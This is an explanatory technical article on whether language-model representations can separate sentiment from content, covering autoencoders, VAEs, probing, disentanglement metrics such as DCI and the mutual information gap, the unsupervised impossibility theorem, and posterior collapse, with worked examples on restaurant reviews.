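# Disentangled representations in language models: can sentiment be separated from content?

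## What would it mean to separate sentiment from content?

A language model stores a text as a list of numbers, and each number typically depends on several properties of the text, such as its topic, grammar and mood. In a disentangled representation, separate parts of the list represent separate properties. Researchers working on text have concentrated on sentiment (whether a text expresses approval or disapproval) and have tried to build models that store it apart from everything else the text says.

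If a language model stored sentiment separately from content, a program could read a sentence's sentiment on its own, or replace it without changing the rest. *Generic resources are what you need* (2021) reprints customer reviews from Yelp, a site where people rate local businesses, beside versions that human writers produced with the opposite sentiment. One review reads "it's small yet they make you feel right at home"; the flipped version ends "like a stranger". Both sentences are about a small place and how its staff treat visitors, so the model could store that content once and would need a separate value for each sentence only for the sentiment.

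Even in this pair, sentiment and content don't separate completely. In the original, "small" is a drawback that the welcome makes up for, but in the flipped version it sounds more like a reason to expect a welcome that never came. Researchers disagree about where content ends and sentiment begins, but much of their work on separating the two starts from the autoencoder.

### Codes and autoencoders

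An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together to reproduce an input. The encoder turns a sentence into a vector called the latent code, which is usually much smaller than the input, and the decoder turns that vector back into a sentence. The code is called "latent" because nobody specifies what each number in it should stand for.

John, Bahuleyan and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, built an autoencoder of this kind for reviews. Their encoder takes in the words x₁, x₂ and so on in order and converts its final internal state into a code h. Their decoder gives each word a probability, based on h and the words before it, and training minimises

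−Σₜ log p(xₜ | h, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

which is zero only when the decoder is certain of every correct word. They then divide h into two stretches: an attribute code of 8 numbers for sentiment, which they call the style, and a content code of 128 numbers for the rest. Dividing a vector only labels its positions, though. The copying loss can be just as low if the sentiment sits in the content code, or in both codes, so any separation has to come from something extra in the training.

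The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, replaces the single vector with a probability distribution. For each input x the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every dimension of the code. The model draws a random code z from those bell curves and passes it to the decoder. Training maximises

L(x) = E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

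Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes, p(x | z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the original input, and E is an average over draws of z. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal in each dimension. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The expression is a lower bound on the log-probability the model assigns to x, so raising it tends to make the model fit the data better.

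The first term favors codes from which the decoder can reconstruct the input, while the KL term penalizes codes whose distribution differs from the prior. With normal distributions, the penalty for one dimension is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If a dimension has these values for every sentence, it produces noise from the same distribution each time and gives the decoder no information. To carry information, it has to move away from the prior, which improves the objective only when the gain in reconstruction exceeds the penalty.

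John and colleagues point out that, for text, the random draws spread each sentence over a neighbourhood of codes. This smooths the space, which helps the model produce a fluent sentence after somebody alters a code by hand. The prior may also help separate factors, because its dimensions are independent. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation Learning*, suggest that the pull towards this prior may be why the variational autoencoder can separate some factors in simple image collections, although it does so poorly on more complex ones.

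### Probes, adversaries and mutual information

To find out whether a code contains sentiment, researchers train a probe, a classifier that learns to predict the sentiment label from the codes produced by a trained, frozen encoder. When John and colleagues did this with their Yelp codes, classifiers trained on the attribute code were right 97.4% of the time. Those trained on the plain autoencoder's content code were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for always guessing the more common label. Sentiment that a probe still finds in a code meant to be free of it is called leakage.

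An adversary is also a classifier, but it trains together with the encoder. It learns to predict sentiment from the content code while the encoder learns to make those predictions uninformative. Even if the adversary fails during training, a new probe may still find sentiment in the code, so the failure is weaker evidence of separation than it seems.

A probe's failure, too, is a fact about that probe. Mutual information does away with the choice of classifier. For an attribute A and a content code C it is

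I(A; C) = Σ p(a, c) log₂ [ p(a, c) / ( p(a) p(c) ) ]

where the sum runs over every pair of an attribute value a and a code value c (for continuous codes an integral takes its place). If the two are independent, p(a, c) equals p(a) p(c), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total. The same quantity is the drop in uncertainty about A that comes from learning C. When half of all reviews are positive, not knowing the sentiment of one amounts to one bit of uncertainty. A code that settles the matter carries one bit about sentiment. A code that lets a reader guess correctly nine times in ten, whatever its value, carries about 0.53 bits. At zero bits no classifier of any power can beat guessing. The difficulty is that nobody knows the exact probabilities of codes with 128 dimensions, so researchers have to estimate the figure.

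### Three meanings of "disentangled"

Almudévar and Ortega (2024) observe in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* that "disentangled representation" has no widely agreed definition. The term refers to at least three properties, and a representation can have one without another.

The most direct definition of separation is that the content code C does not help predict the attribute A, here sentiment, so their mutual information I(A; C) is 0. This definition does not specify what information either part of the representation must contain.

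Another meaning of separation is that each dimension of the code tracks one factor, where a factor is any property that varies across the data. Almudévar and Ortega find two converse versions of this requirement in the literature. Some researchers require that a change in one dimension correspond to a change in a single factor, while others require that a change in one factor move only a single dimension. Two related terms are modularity, which means that each dimension captures at most one factor, and compactness, which means that a single dimension captures each factor. A third requirement, explicitness, is that the factors can be recovered from the code. An attribute code of eight numbers is not strictly compact if sentiment is spread over all eight.

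Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, are less strict about dimensions. They start from transformations, such as moving an object or recolouring it, and call a vector representation disentangled if it splits into subspaces of any size, each affected by only one kind of transformation. On this definition, rotations about the three axes must share a subspace, because turning a solid object 90° about one axis and then another leaves it in a different orientation from the same turns in the opposite order. The list of transformations is obvious for a coloured object on a grid, but somebody has to propose one for a restaurant review.

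The remaining meaning is control, where changing one part of the code changes only one property of the output. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits this into two conditions, neither of which implies the other. For reviews, the attribute code is consistent if keeping it fixed keeps the sentiment of the output fixed, however the content code changes. It is restrictive if changing it changes only the sentiment.

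A toy example shows that a representation can have some of these properties without the others. The reviews in this example differ only in topic (food = 0, service = 1) and sentiment (bad = 0, good = 1), and all four combinations are equally common. The content code c stores the topic. The attribute code s is 1 when the topic and sentiment numbers differ and 0 when they match, so it does not store the sentiment itself.

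| Review | Topic | Sentiment | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food was bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The food was good | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The service was bad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The service was good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Knowing the content code c leaves positive and negative sentiment equally likely, so I(A; C) = 0 and c contains no information about sentiment. Flipping the sentiment code s while holding c fixed reverses the sentiment and changes nothing else, so s is restrictive. But s alone does not indicate sentiment, since a search for reviews with s = 1 returns praise for the food mixed with complaints about the service. It is also not consistent, because flipping c while holding s fixed changes "the food was good" to "the service was bad".

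Among 12,800 image models, Shu and colleagues found one in which changing a certain dimension altered only an object's colour, but the resulting colour also depended on the values of the other dimensions. In another model, a dimension reliably set the colour but also changed other properties, such as the type of object.

In *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) describe an encoder that copies every factor into every part of the code, paired with a decoder that takes only one factor from each part. In a review model built this way, a probe would easily find sentiment in the content code, but editing the attribute code would change only the sentiment, because the decoder ignores the copy in the content code. They also describe an encoder that gives every input the same code. This encoder is perfectly modular and leaks no sentiment,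 because it retains no information about the input. They conclude that a definition of disentanglement needs both modularity and explicitness.

In the toy example, topic and sentiment were independent. Suppose instead that 80% of food reviews are good but only 40% of service reviews are, with the two topics equally common. Then 60% of all reviews are good, and a probe that sees only the topic can be right about the sentiment 70% of the time. The mutual information between the content code and the sentiment is about 0.12 bits, even though the code stores only the topic. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of a banana, whose colour can be identified as probably yellow from the part of the code that records its shape. They propose testing whether the content code C adds nothing about the sentiment A once the topic T is known, or I(C; A | T) = 0. That works here because the topic is known by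 construction, but for real reviews somebody would have to label the content. The 65.8% on the Yelp content code could therefore come from sentiment that the encoder failed to remove, or from subjects that people tend to praise or complain about, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Where the idea came from

The goal predates modern language models. In 1989 Horace Barlow and two colleagues described factorial codes, in which the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code symbols, so the symbols are statistically independent. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, proposed a way for neural networks to find them. Each unit of the code has a predictor that learns to guess its value from the other units, while the unit learns to be unpredictable. In the version he preferred, one side lowers the same quantity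 that the other raises, which makes the predictors an early form of adversary. But independence does not guarantee that the units mean anything to a person. The code in the table above is perfectly factorial, yet one of its two symbols mixes topic and sentiment.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, made disentangling a general aim for neural networks. They distinguish it from the older aim of invariance, which means building features that discard information about irrelevant variation. Since it is hard to know in advance which information a later task will need, they recommend disentangling as many factors as possible while "discarding as little information about the data as is practical". By that standard, a content code that excludes sentiment is only an invariant feature, and a disentangled representation must also include a separate code for sentiment.

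Many early models for disentangling representations came from vision, where light, shape and shadow mix in every pixel. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) uses photographs of faces, in which a person's identity can obscure the expression that a program is supposed to recognise. In *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks*, an autoencoder with an added penalty separates handwriting style from the digit on the page. *Disentangling Factors of Variation in Deep Representation Using Adversarial Training* comes closest to the division that text researchers wanted, with one code for what matters to a task and a complementary code for everything else. That model learns from observations known to belong together, such as pictures of one object from different viewpoints. Such pictures are easy to take, but a review seldom comes with a second version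 that makes the same points with the opposite sentiment, so most work on sentiment uses non-parallel data, in which sentences are labelled but not paired.

The properties that the separation needs depend on its use. The most common use is controlled rewriting, or style transfer. The model of John and colleagues, for example, turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very good". This requires a part of the code that changes only sentiment, and another copy of the sentiment elsewhere does no harm as long as the decoder ignores it. Searching by one aspect, such as finding every complaint regardless of subject, requires an attribute code that means the same thing in every review, which the matching rule in the table does not provide. Interpretability requires much the same, since a person inspecting the code must be able to say what each part stands for. Fairness has a stricter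 requirement, that the content code hold no copy of an attribute such as gender or race, because the purpose is to keep that attribute out of a decision. If a hiring system reads application letters through a content code that still contains the applicant's gender, it can use that information, however cleanly the attribute code controls the wording.

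## How is separation measured?

Each of the three meanings of disentanglement needs its own test. To check whether the content code predicts sentiment, researchers train a probe on it. To check whether each number in a code tracks one factor, they compare every number with every labelled factor and summarize the results in a score. To check control, they change one part of the code, decode the result and measure what changed in the text. Vishnubhotla, Hirst and Rudzicz (2021), in *An Evaluation of Disentangled Representation Learning for Texts*, criticize some studies of divided text codes for reporting only how well the model rewrites sentences, which leaves the other two meanings untested.

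### Reading an attribute from a code

A probe's accuracy means little without the majority-class rate, which is the score for always guessing the more common label. Probes scored 65.8% on the plain content code of John and colleagues, which is almost 16 points above a coin toss but only 5.6 points above the majority-class rate. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) discard examples of the more common class until the two classes are equal, so the majority-class rate is 50%.

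If a probe reliably beats the majority-class rate on texts it did not train on, the code contains information about the attribute. A failure, however, shows only that this probe, with this much training data, did not detect the attribute. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, point out that a linear predictor can extract only what a code represents explicitly. In the four-review example from the previous section, the sentiment is good exactly when c and s differ. Logistic regression, a common probe that adds up weighted code numbers, learns weights of zero on this data and does no better than chance, while a decision tree that tests c and then s is right every time.

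A divided code allows four such tests. The attribute code should predict the attribute, and the content code should predict the content. Predicting the attribute from the content code, or the content from the attribute code, should work no better than guessing. These last two tests are called cross-aspect classification. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran them on PersonageNLG, a collection of 88,000 artificial restaurant descriptions. Each description expresses a known list of facts, such as cuisine and customer rating, in the style of one of five personality types, so both the content and the attribute have labels.

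With a plain autoencoder, a probe predicted the personality from the content code with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 accounts for both false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). A probe predicted the facts from the attribute code with a score of 0.73. Training with labels for both aspects lowered these scores to 0.23 and 0.60. If the five personalities are equally common, 0.23 is close to guessing, so testing only the content code would suggest nearly complete separation, even though the attribute code still held many of the facts. Reviews rarely come with a list of facts, so testing the attribute code on Yelp requires a substitute for that list. John and colleagues use the review's words, excluding sentiment words and very common words.

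A code can also pass all four tests while storing very little. Suppose an attribute code records only "positive" or "negative". A sentiment probe will score perfectly, even though "lunch was fine" and "the best meal of my life" get the same code. Retrieval tests can expose this. The researcher picks a sentence, ranks the others by how close their codes are to its code, and checks whether the nearest ones are similar. Sentences with close content codes should be paraphrases, and sentences with close attribute codes should be written in the same manner.

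On the restaurant descriptions, the sentence with the nearest attribute code shared 57% of its non-content wording with the original under the plain autoencoder, and 70% after training with labels. This gain is modest compared with the drop from 0.96 to 0.23 in the crossed test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that a model trained with class labels learns to sort texts by personality but doesn't learn much about the wording that conveys it. The two kinds of test did agree on eight aligned translations of the Bible. Training with paraphrases reduced the score for guessing the translation from the content code from 0.64 to 0.12, about what random guessing would give, and raised the share of true paraphrases among the five nearest content codes from 0.25 to 0.72.

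### Scoring single dimensions

Probes test a code as a whole, whereas the second meaning of disentanglement concerns its individual dimensions. Eastwood and Williams measure three properties (DCI). Disentanglement, which the previous section called modularity, is high when each dimension helps to predict only one factor. Completeness, which it called compactness, is high when each factor can be predicted from a single dimension. Informativeness is how accurately the code predicts the factors.

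The calculation starts with one predictor per factor, of a kind that also reports how much it relied on each dimension. Let R(i, j) be the importance of dimension i for predicting factor j, with K factors and M dimensions. Dividing each row of R by its sum gives shares P(i, j), and dividing each column by its sum gives shares Q(i, j). Then

disentanglement of dimension i = 1 + Σⱼ P(i, j) log_K P(i, j)

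completeness of factor j = 1 + Σᵢ Q(i, j) log_M Q(i, j)

The sums are negative entropies. Because the logarithm's base is the number of possible places, an even spread gives an entropy of 1 and a score of 0. The overall disentanglement score is the average of the dimensions' scores, weighted by each dimension's total importance, so unused dimensions have no effect.

For example, a review code might have one number for content and two for sentiment, with the content number also carrying a little information about sentiment. The importances in each factor's column add up to 1.

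| Dimension | Importance for topic | Importance for sentiment | Row shares | Disentanglement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (content code) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| 2 (attribute code) | 0 | 0.4 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 (attribute code) | 0 | 0.4 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Each row's entropy uses logarithms of base 2 because there are two factors. The first row has an entropy of 0.65 and therefore a score of 0.35. The other two rows each score 1 and have a weight of 0.2, so the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.61. The completeness measure uses base 3 because there are three dimensions. Topic is encoded in one dimension, so it scores 1. Sentiment is spread across all three with shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which gives an entropy of 0.96 and a score of 0.04. The average completeness is 0.52.

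Without the leak, dimensions 2 and 3 each have an importance of 0.5 for sentiment. Disentanglement rises to 1, but the completeness of sentiment reaches only 1 − log₃ 2 = 0.37. Completeness is lower because the attribute code uses two numbers for sentiment, even though the content and attribute codes are perfectly separate. For an attribute code of eight numbers, like the one John and colleagues use, low completeness is to be expected and does not show whether there is leakage.

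Informativeness needs to be reported alongside disentanglement and completeness. Importances that are scaled to add up to 1 for each factor do so even if the predictor barely beats guessing, in which case the other two scores reflect noise. The choice of predictor also affects the scores. Eastwood and Williams trained several models on about 143,000 computer-drawn images of a teapot that varied in viewpoint and colour. For the same variational autoencoder code, disentanglement was 0.67 when the importances came from a linear predictor and 0.86 when they came from a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

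The mutual information gap, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced, needs no predictor. For each factor v it takes the two dimensions that share the most information with v and computes

[ I(z₁; v) − I(z₂; v) ] / H(v)

where z₁ is the most informative dimension, z₂ is the runner-up and H(v) is the uncertainty about v before anyone sees the code. The final score is the average over factors. It is 1 when one dimension determines each factor and no other dimension carries anything about it.

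Chen and colleagues designed the gap to penalise codes in which every dimension mixes several factors, and it does so when two or more dimensions carry similar amounts of information about the same factor. But Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, observe that it does not penalise one dimension for capturing several factors. Suppose a code's first dimension numbers the four kinds of review in the earlier example 0, 1, 2 and 3, and its second dimension is constant. The first dimension alone determines both topic and sentiment, so the gap is a perfect 1, while DCI disentanglement is 0. The two metrics also disagree, though less sharply, on trained models. Locatello and colleagues compare two image models that look about equally disentangled. One scores 0.66 on the gap and 0.77 on DCI disentanglement, and the other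 scores 0.33 and 0.94, so the metrics rank them in opposite orders.

A third score, the mean correlation coefficient, is common in research on identifiability, meaning whether data and stated assumptions determine the true factors. Researchers pair each factor with a different dimension, choosing the pairs that make the correlations as strong as possible. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) defines the score as the average absolute correlation over the matched pairs. In the four-review example, the matched pairs are c with topic (correlation 1) and s with sentiment (correlation 0), so the score is 0.5.

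In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested this coefficient on codes they wrote by formula, so they knew the right answer. A code that kept one factor perfectly and lost all the others scored 1.0, because the coefficient counts only matched pairs. When the factors were strongly correlated, a code that mixed all of them in every dimension scored as high as 0.97. This second problem matters for reviews, where topic and sentiment often go together. Mueller and colleagues guard against it by measuring the correlations on test sentences in which the labelled properties vary independently.

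Random numbers can also score well. When a code had half as many dimensions as there were samples, pure noise reached 0.83, because with many dimensions some will match each factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues consider the coefficient unreliable once the number of dimensions exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. John and colleagues' 136-dimensional code would therefore need at least 1,360 labelled reviews, and a language model's 4,096-dimensional internal vector would need more than 40,000. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting a random code's score beside the real one as a baseline, like the majority-class rate for a probe.

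### Six metrics and two perfect codes

The metrics differ in which codes they give a perfect score, even when the factors are independent and nothing is trained. Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, showed this with sequences of four letters, A to D, each of which takes one of 20 values (A1 to A20, and so on). They assigned two codes by hand, one that gives each letter its own dimension and one that gives each letter two dimensions of its own. Both codes are ideal by construction because no dimension mixes letters.

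Besides DCI and the mutual information gap, they applied four other metrics. The fixed-factor classifier, which Higgins and others proposed in 2017, takes pairs of texts that share the value of one factor and predicts which factor it is from the average differences between their codes. Kim and Mnih's vote finds the dimension that varies least while one factor stays fixed, and uses it to predict the factor. Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score measures how far each dimension shares information with only one factor. The separated attribute predictability score (SAP) trains a classifier on each dimension alone and takes the difference in accuracy between the two best dimensions.

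| Metric | One dimension per letter | Two dimensions per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-factor classifier | 100 | 100 |
| Kim and Mnih's vote | 100 | 100 |
| Modularity | 100 | 100 |
| Mutual information gap | 81.05 | 5.73 |
| DCI | 66.47 | 63.45 |
| SAP | 4.68 | 3.98 |

The three metrics that give 100 to both codes don't depend on how many dimensions a factor occupies. If A stays fixed, both of its dimensions stay fixed, and either one is enough to identify A. The mutual information gap is the difference between how much information the two most informative dimensions carry about a factor. In the second code, A's two dimensions carry almost exactly the same amount of information about it, so the gap is close to zero even though no factors are entangled.

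The first code probably scores 81.05 because of how the metric estimates information. The metric sorts each dimension's values into 20 equal bins, but Zhang and colleagues randomly chose the 20 positions that represent a letter's values. Some bins therefore contain two or three values, and the difference between those values is lost. On average, 20 random positions in 20 bins preserve about 81.5% of the information, close to the reported score. In the second code, this loss differs between a letter's two dimensions, which would explain why the gap is 5.73 rather than zero.

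In Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode for DCI, the disentanglement score measures how far one factor spreads over the dimensions, which Eastwood and Williams call completeness. Noise-free importances would give a score of 100 for the first code and 67 for the second. The 66.47 therefore suggests that the random forest used to compute the importances gave some weight to dimensions unrelated to the letter. SAP, which is a difference between accuracies, is low for both codes, probably because a linear classifier given one number cannot reliably distinguish 20 neighbouring values, so even the highest accuracy is low.

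All six metrics also require knowing every factor in advance. That is easy for letter sequences, but nobody has a complete list of the factors that vary between restaurant reviews.

### Changing the code and measuring the output

Several of the metrics above hold a factor fixed in the text and examine the code. A test of control instead changes the code and examines the resulting text. It has to measure as many attributes of the text as possible, because a change that turns a complaint into praise may also change the subject, for example from a waiter to a dessert.

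Vishnubhotla and colleagues test control by taking two descriptions that state the same facts in different styles, combining the content code of one with the attribute code of the other, and decoding the result. The output should match the second description. Their best model's output shared 0.72 of that description's stylistic wording but only 0.39 of its content. When they used the same model's content code for retrieval, the nearest sentence matched the original's content almost perfectly, at 0.99. The two content scores are not strictly comparable, because the generated sentences had no labels and the researchers had to compare their words. But the gap is too wide for that difference to explain, which suggests that the decoder failed to use facts that the code contained.

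Mueller and colleagues apply the same idea inside language models by changing one feature, a learned unit that should represent one concept, and recording the effect on voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the sum of the changes in the unrelated ones. If a change meant to make sentiment more positive shifts sentiment by 2 units, tense by 0.5 and subject area by 1.5, selectivity is 2 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 1, which means the side effects together are as large as the intended effect. In their experiments, high DCI disentanglement did not predict high selectivity.

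Probes and dimension scores compare the code with labels and never involve the decoder, so they don't show whether editing a dimension will change the sentiment of the output. A dimension can be an excellent indicator of sentiment while the decoder uses a second copy stored elsewhere in the code, and editing the indicator then has no effect. Even without a second copy, an edit can create a combination that the decoder did not see in training. Few reviews describe a waiter who laughed after spilling the soup and then praise the service, so a decoder that receives this content with a positive sentiment code may change the story to fit. Zhang and colleagues found a related failure in their best-scoring models, where changing one dimension at a time mainly affected the first of the four letters in the output.

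Control tests share a problem with probes, because they usually rely on a classifier to assess the output. Vishnubhotla and colleagues first checked their classifiers on real text. The personality-type classifier reached an F1 score of 0.99, but the Bible-translation classifier reached only 0.72, so some of the failures it reports may be classification errors. A sentiment classifier can also learn to treat food words as praise if most food reviews in the training data are positive. It may then report a change of sentiment when the edit has changed only the subject.

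## Can a model learn the separation without labels?

All the scores in the previous section need labels, but training might not. A model trained on enough reviews could in principle learn that topic and sentiment vary separately, and encode them in separate parts of its code. This is called unsupervised disentanglement, and it would be especially useful for text because most attributes don't come with labels like star ratings. It is impossible for arbitrary data, so the models that come closest on text have built-in assumptions about language. Their designers still need a few labelled sentences to identify which part of the code holds sentiment.

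### The impossibility theorem

The proof comes from Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They assume that independent factors z = (z₁, z₂, …) take random values, and that some process then turns those values into an observation, such as a review. The learner sees only the observations. If there are at least two factors and they have a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions f produce new factors, f(z), that have exactly the same distribution as z, even though each new factor depends on all the old ones at almost every point.

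Two normally distributed factors show how this can happen. Let z₁ be a review's topic, on a scale from food to service, and z₂ its sentiment, on a scale from bad to good. Both are standard normal and independent. Now turn the axes by 45°:

y₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

y₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

Each new coordinate has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, so they are again independent standard normals. A scatter plot of z is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. But the new coordinates mix topic and sentiment. A positive review at z = (1, 1) has y = (1.41, 0), and its negative counterpart at z = (1, −1) has y = (0, −1.41), so changing only the sentiment changes both new coordinates.

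Suppose a process g turns z₁ and z₂ into reviews. Another process could start from y₁ and y₂, rotate them back to z₁ and z₂, and then apply g. Both would produce every review with the same probability, so no collection of reviews can show which process produced it. An encoder that recovers z₁ and z₂ is disentangled if topic and sentiment are the true factors, and entangled if y₁ and y₂ are. People would choose sentiment over a blend of sentiment and topic, but only because they know what the reviews mean, and the learner doesn't have that information. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues point out that the problem remains even with unlimited data, whereas simple methods that use labels would then converge on the right answer.

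The theorem also holds for other distributions, although only the normal distribution gives a round cloud. The proof converts each factor's value to its percentile, converts the percentile to the matching value of a standard normal, rotates, and then reverses both conversions. If both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, for example, the point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (0.99, 0) on the normal scale, (0.70, −0.70) after the 45° turn, and (0.76, 0.24) back on the original scale. The four-review table in the first section is a similar, discrete example. Topic and the matching number s are just as independent and evenly spread as topic and sentiment, so counting reviews wouldn't reveal which pair is the real one.

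The theorem leaves open whether a particular model will succeed on particular data. Real texts come from a restricted process, and a network's design may lead it to learn z rather than y. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods need inductive biases in both the model and the data, so that the model favours certain solutions and those solutions are correct for that kind of data. Independent component analysis, a classical example, can recover independent factors when the observations are linear mixtures of them and the factors are not normally distributed, but this guarantee generally disappears when the mixing is nonlinear. The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect it to extend to dependent ones, such as topic and sentiment in real reviews.

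They then tested how much existing biases help in practice, using more than 12,000 image models. These covered six variants of the variational autoencoder, each trained on seven collections of images with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds (which set a network's starting weights). The choice of variant explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Reconstruction error and the other label-free quantities they tried did not reliably track the scores, so they could not reliably identify the lucky runs. Settings that worked well on one labelled collection did at least as well as a random choice on another in only 59.3% of trials.

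### Why text is harder than images

One of those six variants, the β-VAE, which Higgins and others proposed in 2017, adds a single number β to the objective of the variational autoencoder:

E[ log p(x | z) ] − β KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

For images, β is usually above 1. Averaged over the data, the KL term equals I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ), where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole collection. A larger β therefore limits how much the code can record about each image and pushes the dimensions of the code closer to the independence assumed by the prior. The hope is that, under a tight limit, the most efficient description of an image is a list of its true factors. But rotating the codes changes neither quantity, so both are the same for z and y in the example above. Any preference for z has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the encoder's use of separate noise for each dimension.

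A text decoder depends less on a code, because it can often predict the next word from the preceding ones. The objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the text, so a decoder that models the text as well as possible from preceding words alone already reaches the maximum with a KL of zero. Using the code can't improve on that when β is 1, and when β is above 1, any information in the code lowers the objective. Training therefore tends to produce posterior collapse, in which every sentence gets the same distribution of codes, the prior, and the decoder ignores the code. A common remedy is to set β below 1, but this weakens the pressure that was supposed to separate the factors.

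Zhang and colleagues compared nine such models on two artificial sets of sentences with known factors. Each sentence in the first set, YNOC, states that a person (N) had an occupation (O) in a city (C) in a certain year (Y). The set has 720,000 sentences, built from 10 years, 40 names, 20 occupations, 30 cities and three word orders. The second set, POS, has about 2.9 million grammatical but meaningless sentences, with five words for most parts of speech. Its factors are the parts of speech, and some sentences lack some of them, which makes separation harder.

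The comparison included a plain autoencoder, β-VAEs, models that hold the KL near a fixed target C, and models with an extra penalty that favours sparse codes, in which most values are near zero. Every model had four code dimensions for YNOC, and the figures below are averages over five runs. A dimension counts as active if its mean varies noticeably from sentence to sentence. The last two columns show the number of top-three places across the six metrics from the previous section, apparently with individual runs ranked separately.

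| Model | KL (YNOC) | Reconstruction loss (YNOC) | Active dimensions (YNOC) | Top-three places, YNOC | Top-three places, POS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | – | 8.87 | 4.0 | 1 | 3 |
| VAE (β = 1) | 0.02 | 13.48 | 0.4 | 0 | 3 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.8 | 1.39 | 12.14 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.4 | 3.44 | 10.32 | 1.2 | 1 | 3 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.2 | 4.25 | 9.72 | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |
| KL target, C = 5 | 5.00 | 9.51 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
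| KL target, C = 10 | 10.00 | 9.48 | 3.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Sparse, β = 0.1 | 6.11 | 9.49 | 1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sparse, β = 0.01 | 15.38 | 7.12 | 3.2 | 7 | 1 |

The ordinary VAE has collapsed completely. A model that gave all 720,000 sentences the same probability would have a loss of ln 720,000 = 13.49, and the VAE's loss is 13.48. Its decoder has learned the whole collection and doesn't use the code. Lowering β to 0.2 brings information back into only one dimension of the code, so the four factors can't each have their own dimension.

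The sparse model with β = 0.01 did best on YNOC but took only one place on POS. The collapsed VAE tied for the most places on POS although its KL was 0.01, so a model can rank high on these metrics even when its code holds almost no information. The nine models had close average scores, and scores varied so much between runs of the same model that Zhang and colleagues could not name a winner, as with images. Feeding the code to the decoder at every word, instead of only at the start, helped more consistently. It generally improved the disentanglement scores, and on POS, with the KL held near 5.5, it raised the number of active dimensions from 2.2 to 4.0 out of eight.

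### Holes in the latent space

A code that has avoided collapse may still be impossible to edit. In *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019) trained a β-VAE on Yelp reviews with β at 0.35 and extra training for the encoder. When they checked its 80 dimensions against sentiment labels, one predicted sentiment with about 75% accuracy and the rest were near 50%. When they changed that dimension and decoded the result, a small change often left the sentiment unchanged, and a large one replaced the content too. For example, a complaint about a pizza without toppings or flavour became praise for the service and for food that is "top notch in charlotte".

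Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the decoder trains only on codes the encoder produces. If those codes form separate clusters, an edit can land in the empty space between them, where the decoder has had no training. They call this latent vacancy. They estimated the density of training codes around 1,000 test codes and found that larger edits moved the codes into emptier regions. They also ran a topological analysis, linking nearby codes into a graph, and found one connected piece for a model trained on images but many separate pieces for the model trained on text.

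To close the holes, they split the code into 16 numbers for the properties they want to control and 64 for everything else, and confine the mean of the first part to a triangle:

μ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃

The model learns the corners e₁, e₂ and e₃, and the weights p₁, p₂ and p₃ are positive and add up to 1. A first penalty keeps the corners at right angles to one another, with the same squared length α. The squared length of μ is then α(p₁² + p₂² + p₃²), which is at least α/3, so the KL term can't fall to zero. Every sentence's code could still sit at the centre of the triangle, which would give the decoder no information about the sentence. A second penalty therefore compares each sentence with randomly chosen others and pushes their codes apart until they fill the triangle. To change the sentiment, Xu and colleagues move the code to a corner, which is now in a region the decoder was trained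 on.

The table gives the share of outputs that a classifier assigned to the intended sentiment. It also gives the BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure of how many word sequences the output shares with the original sentence.

| Edit | Intended sentiment | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, by one standard deviation | 26.8% | 27.9 |
| β-VAE, by two standard deviations | 57.5% | 11.7 |
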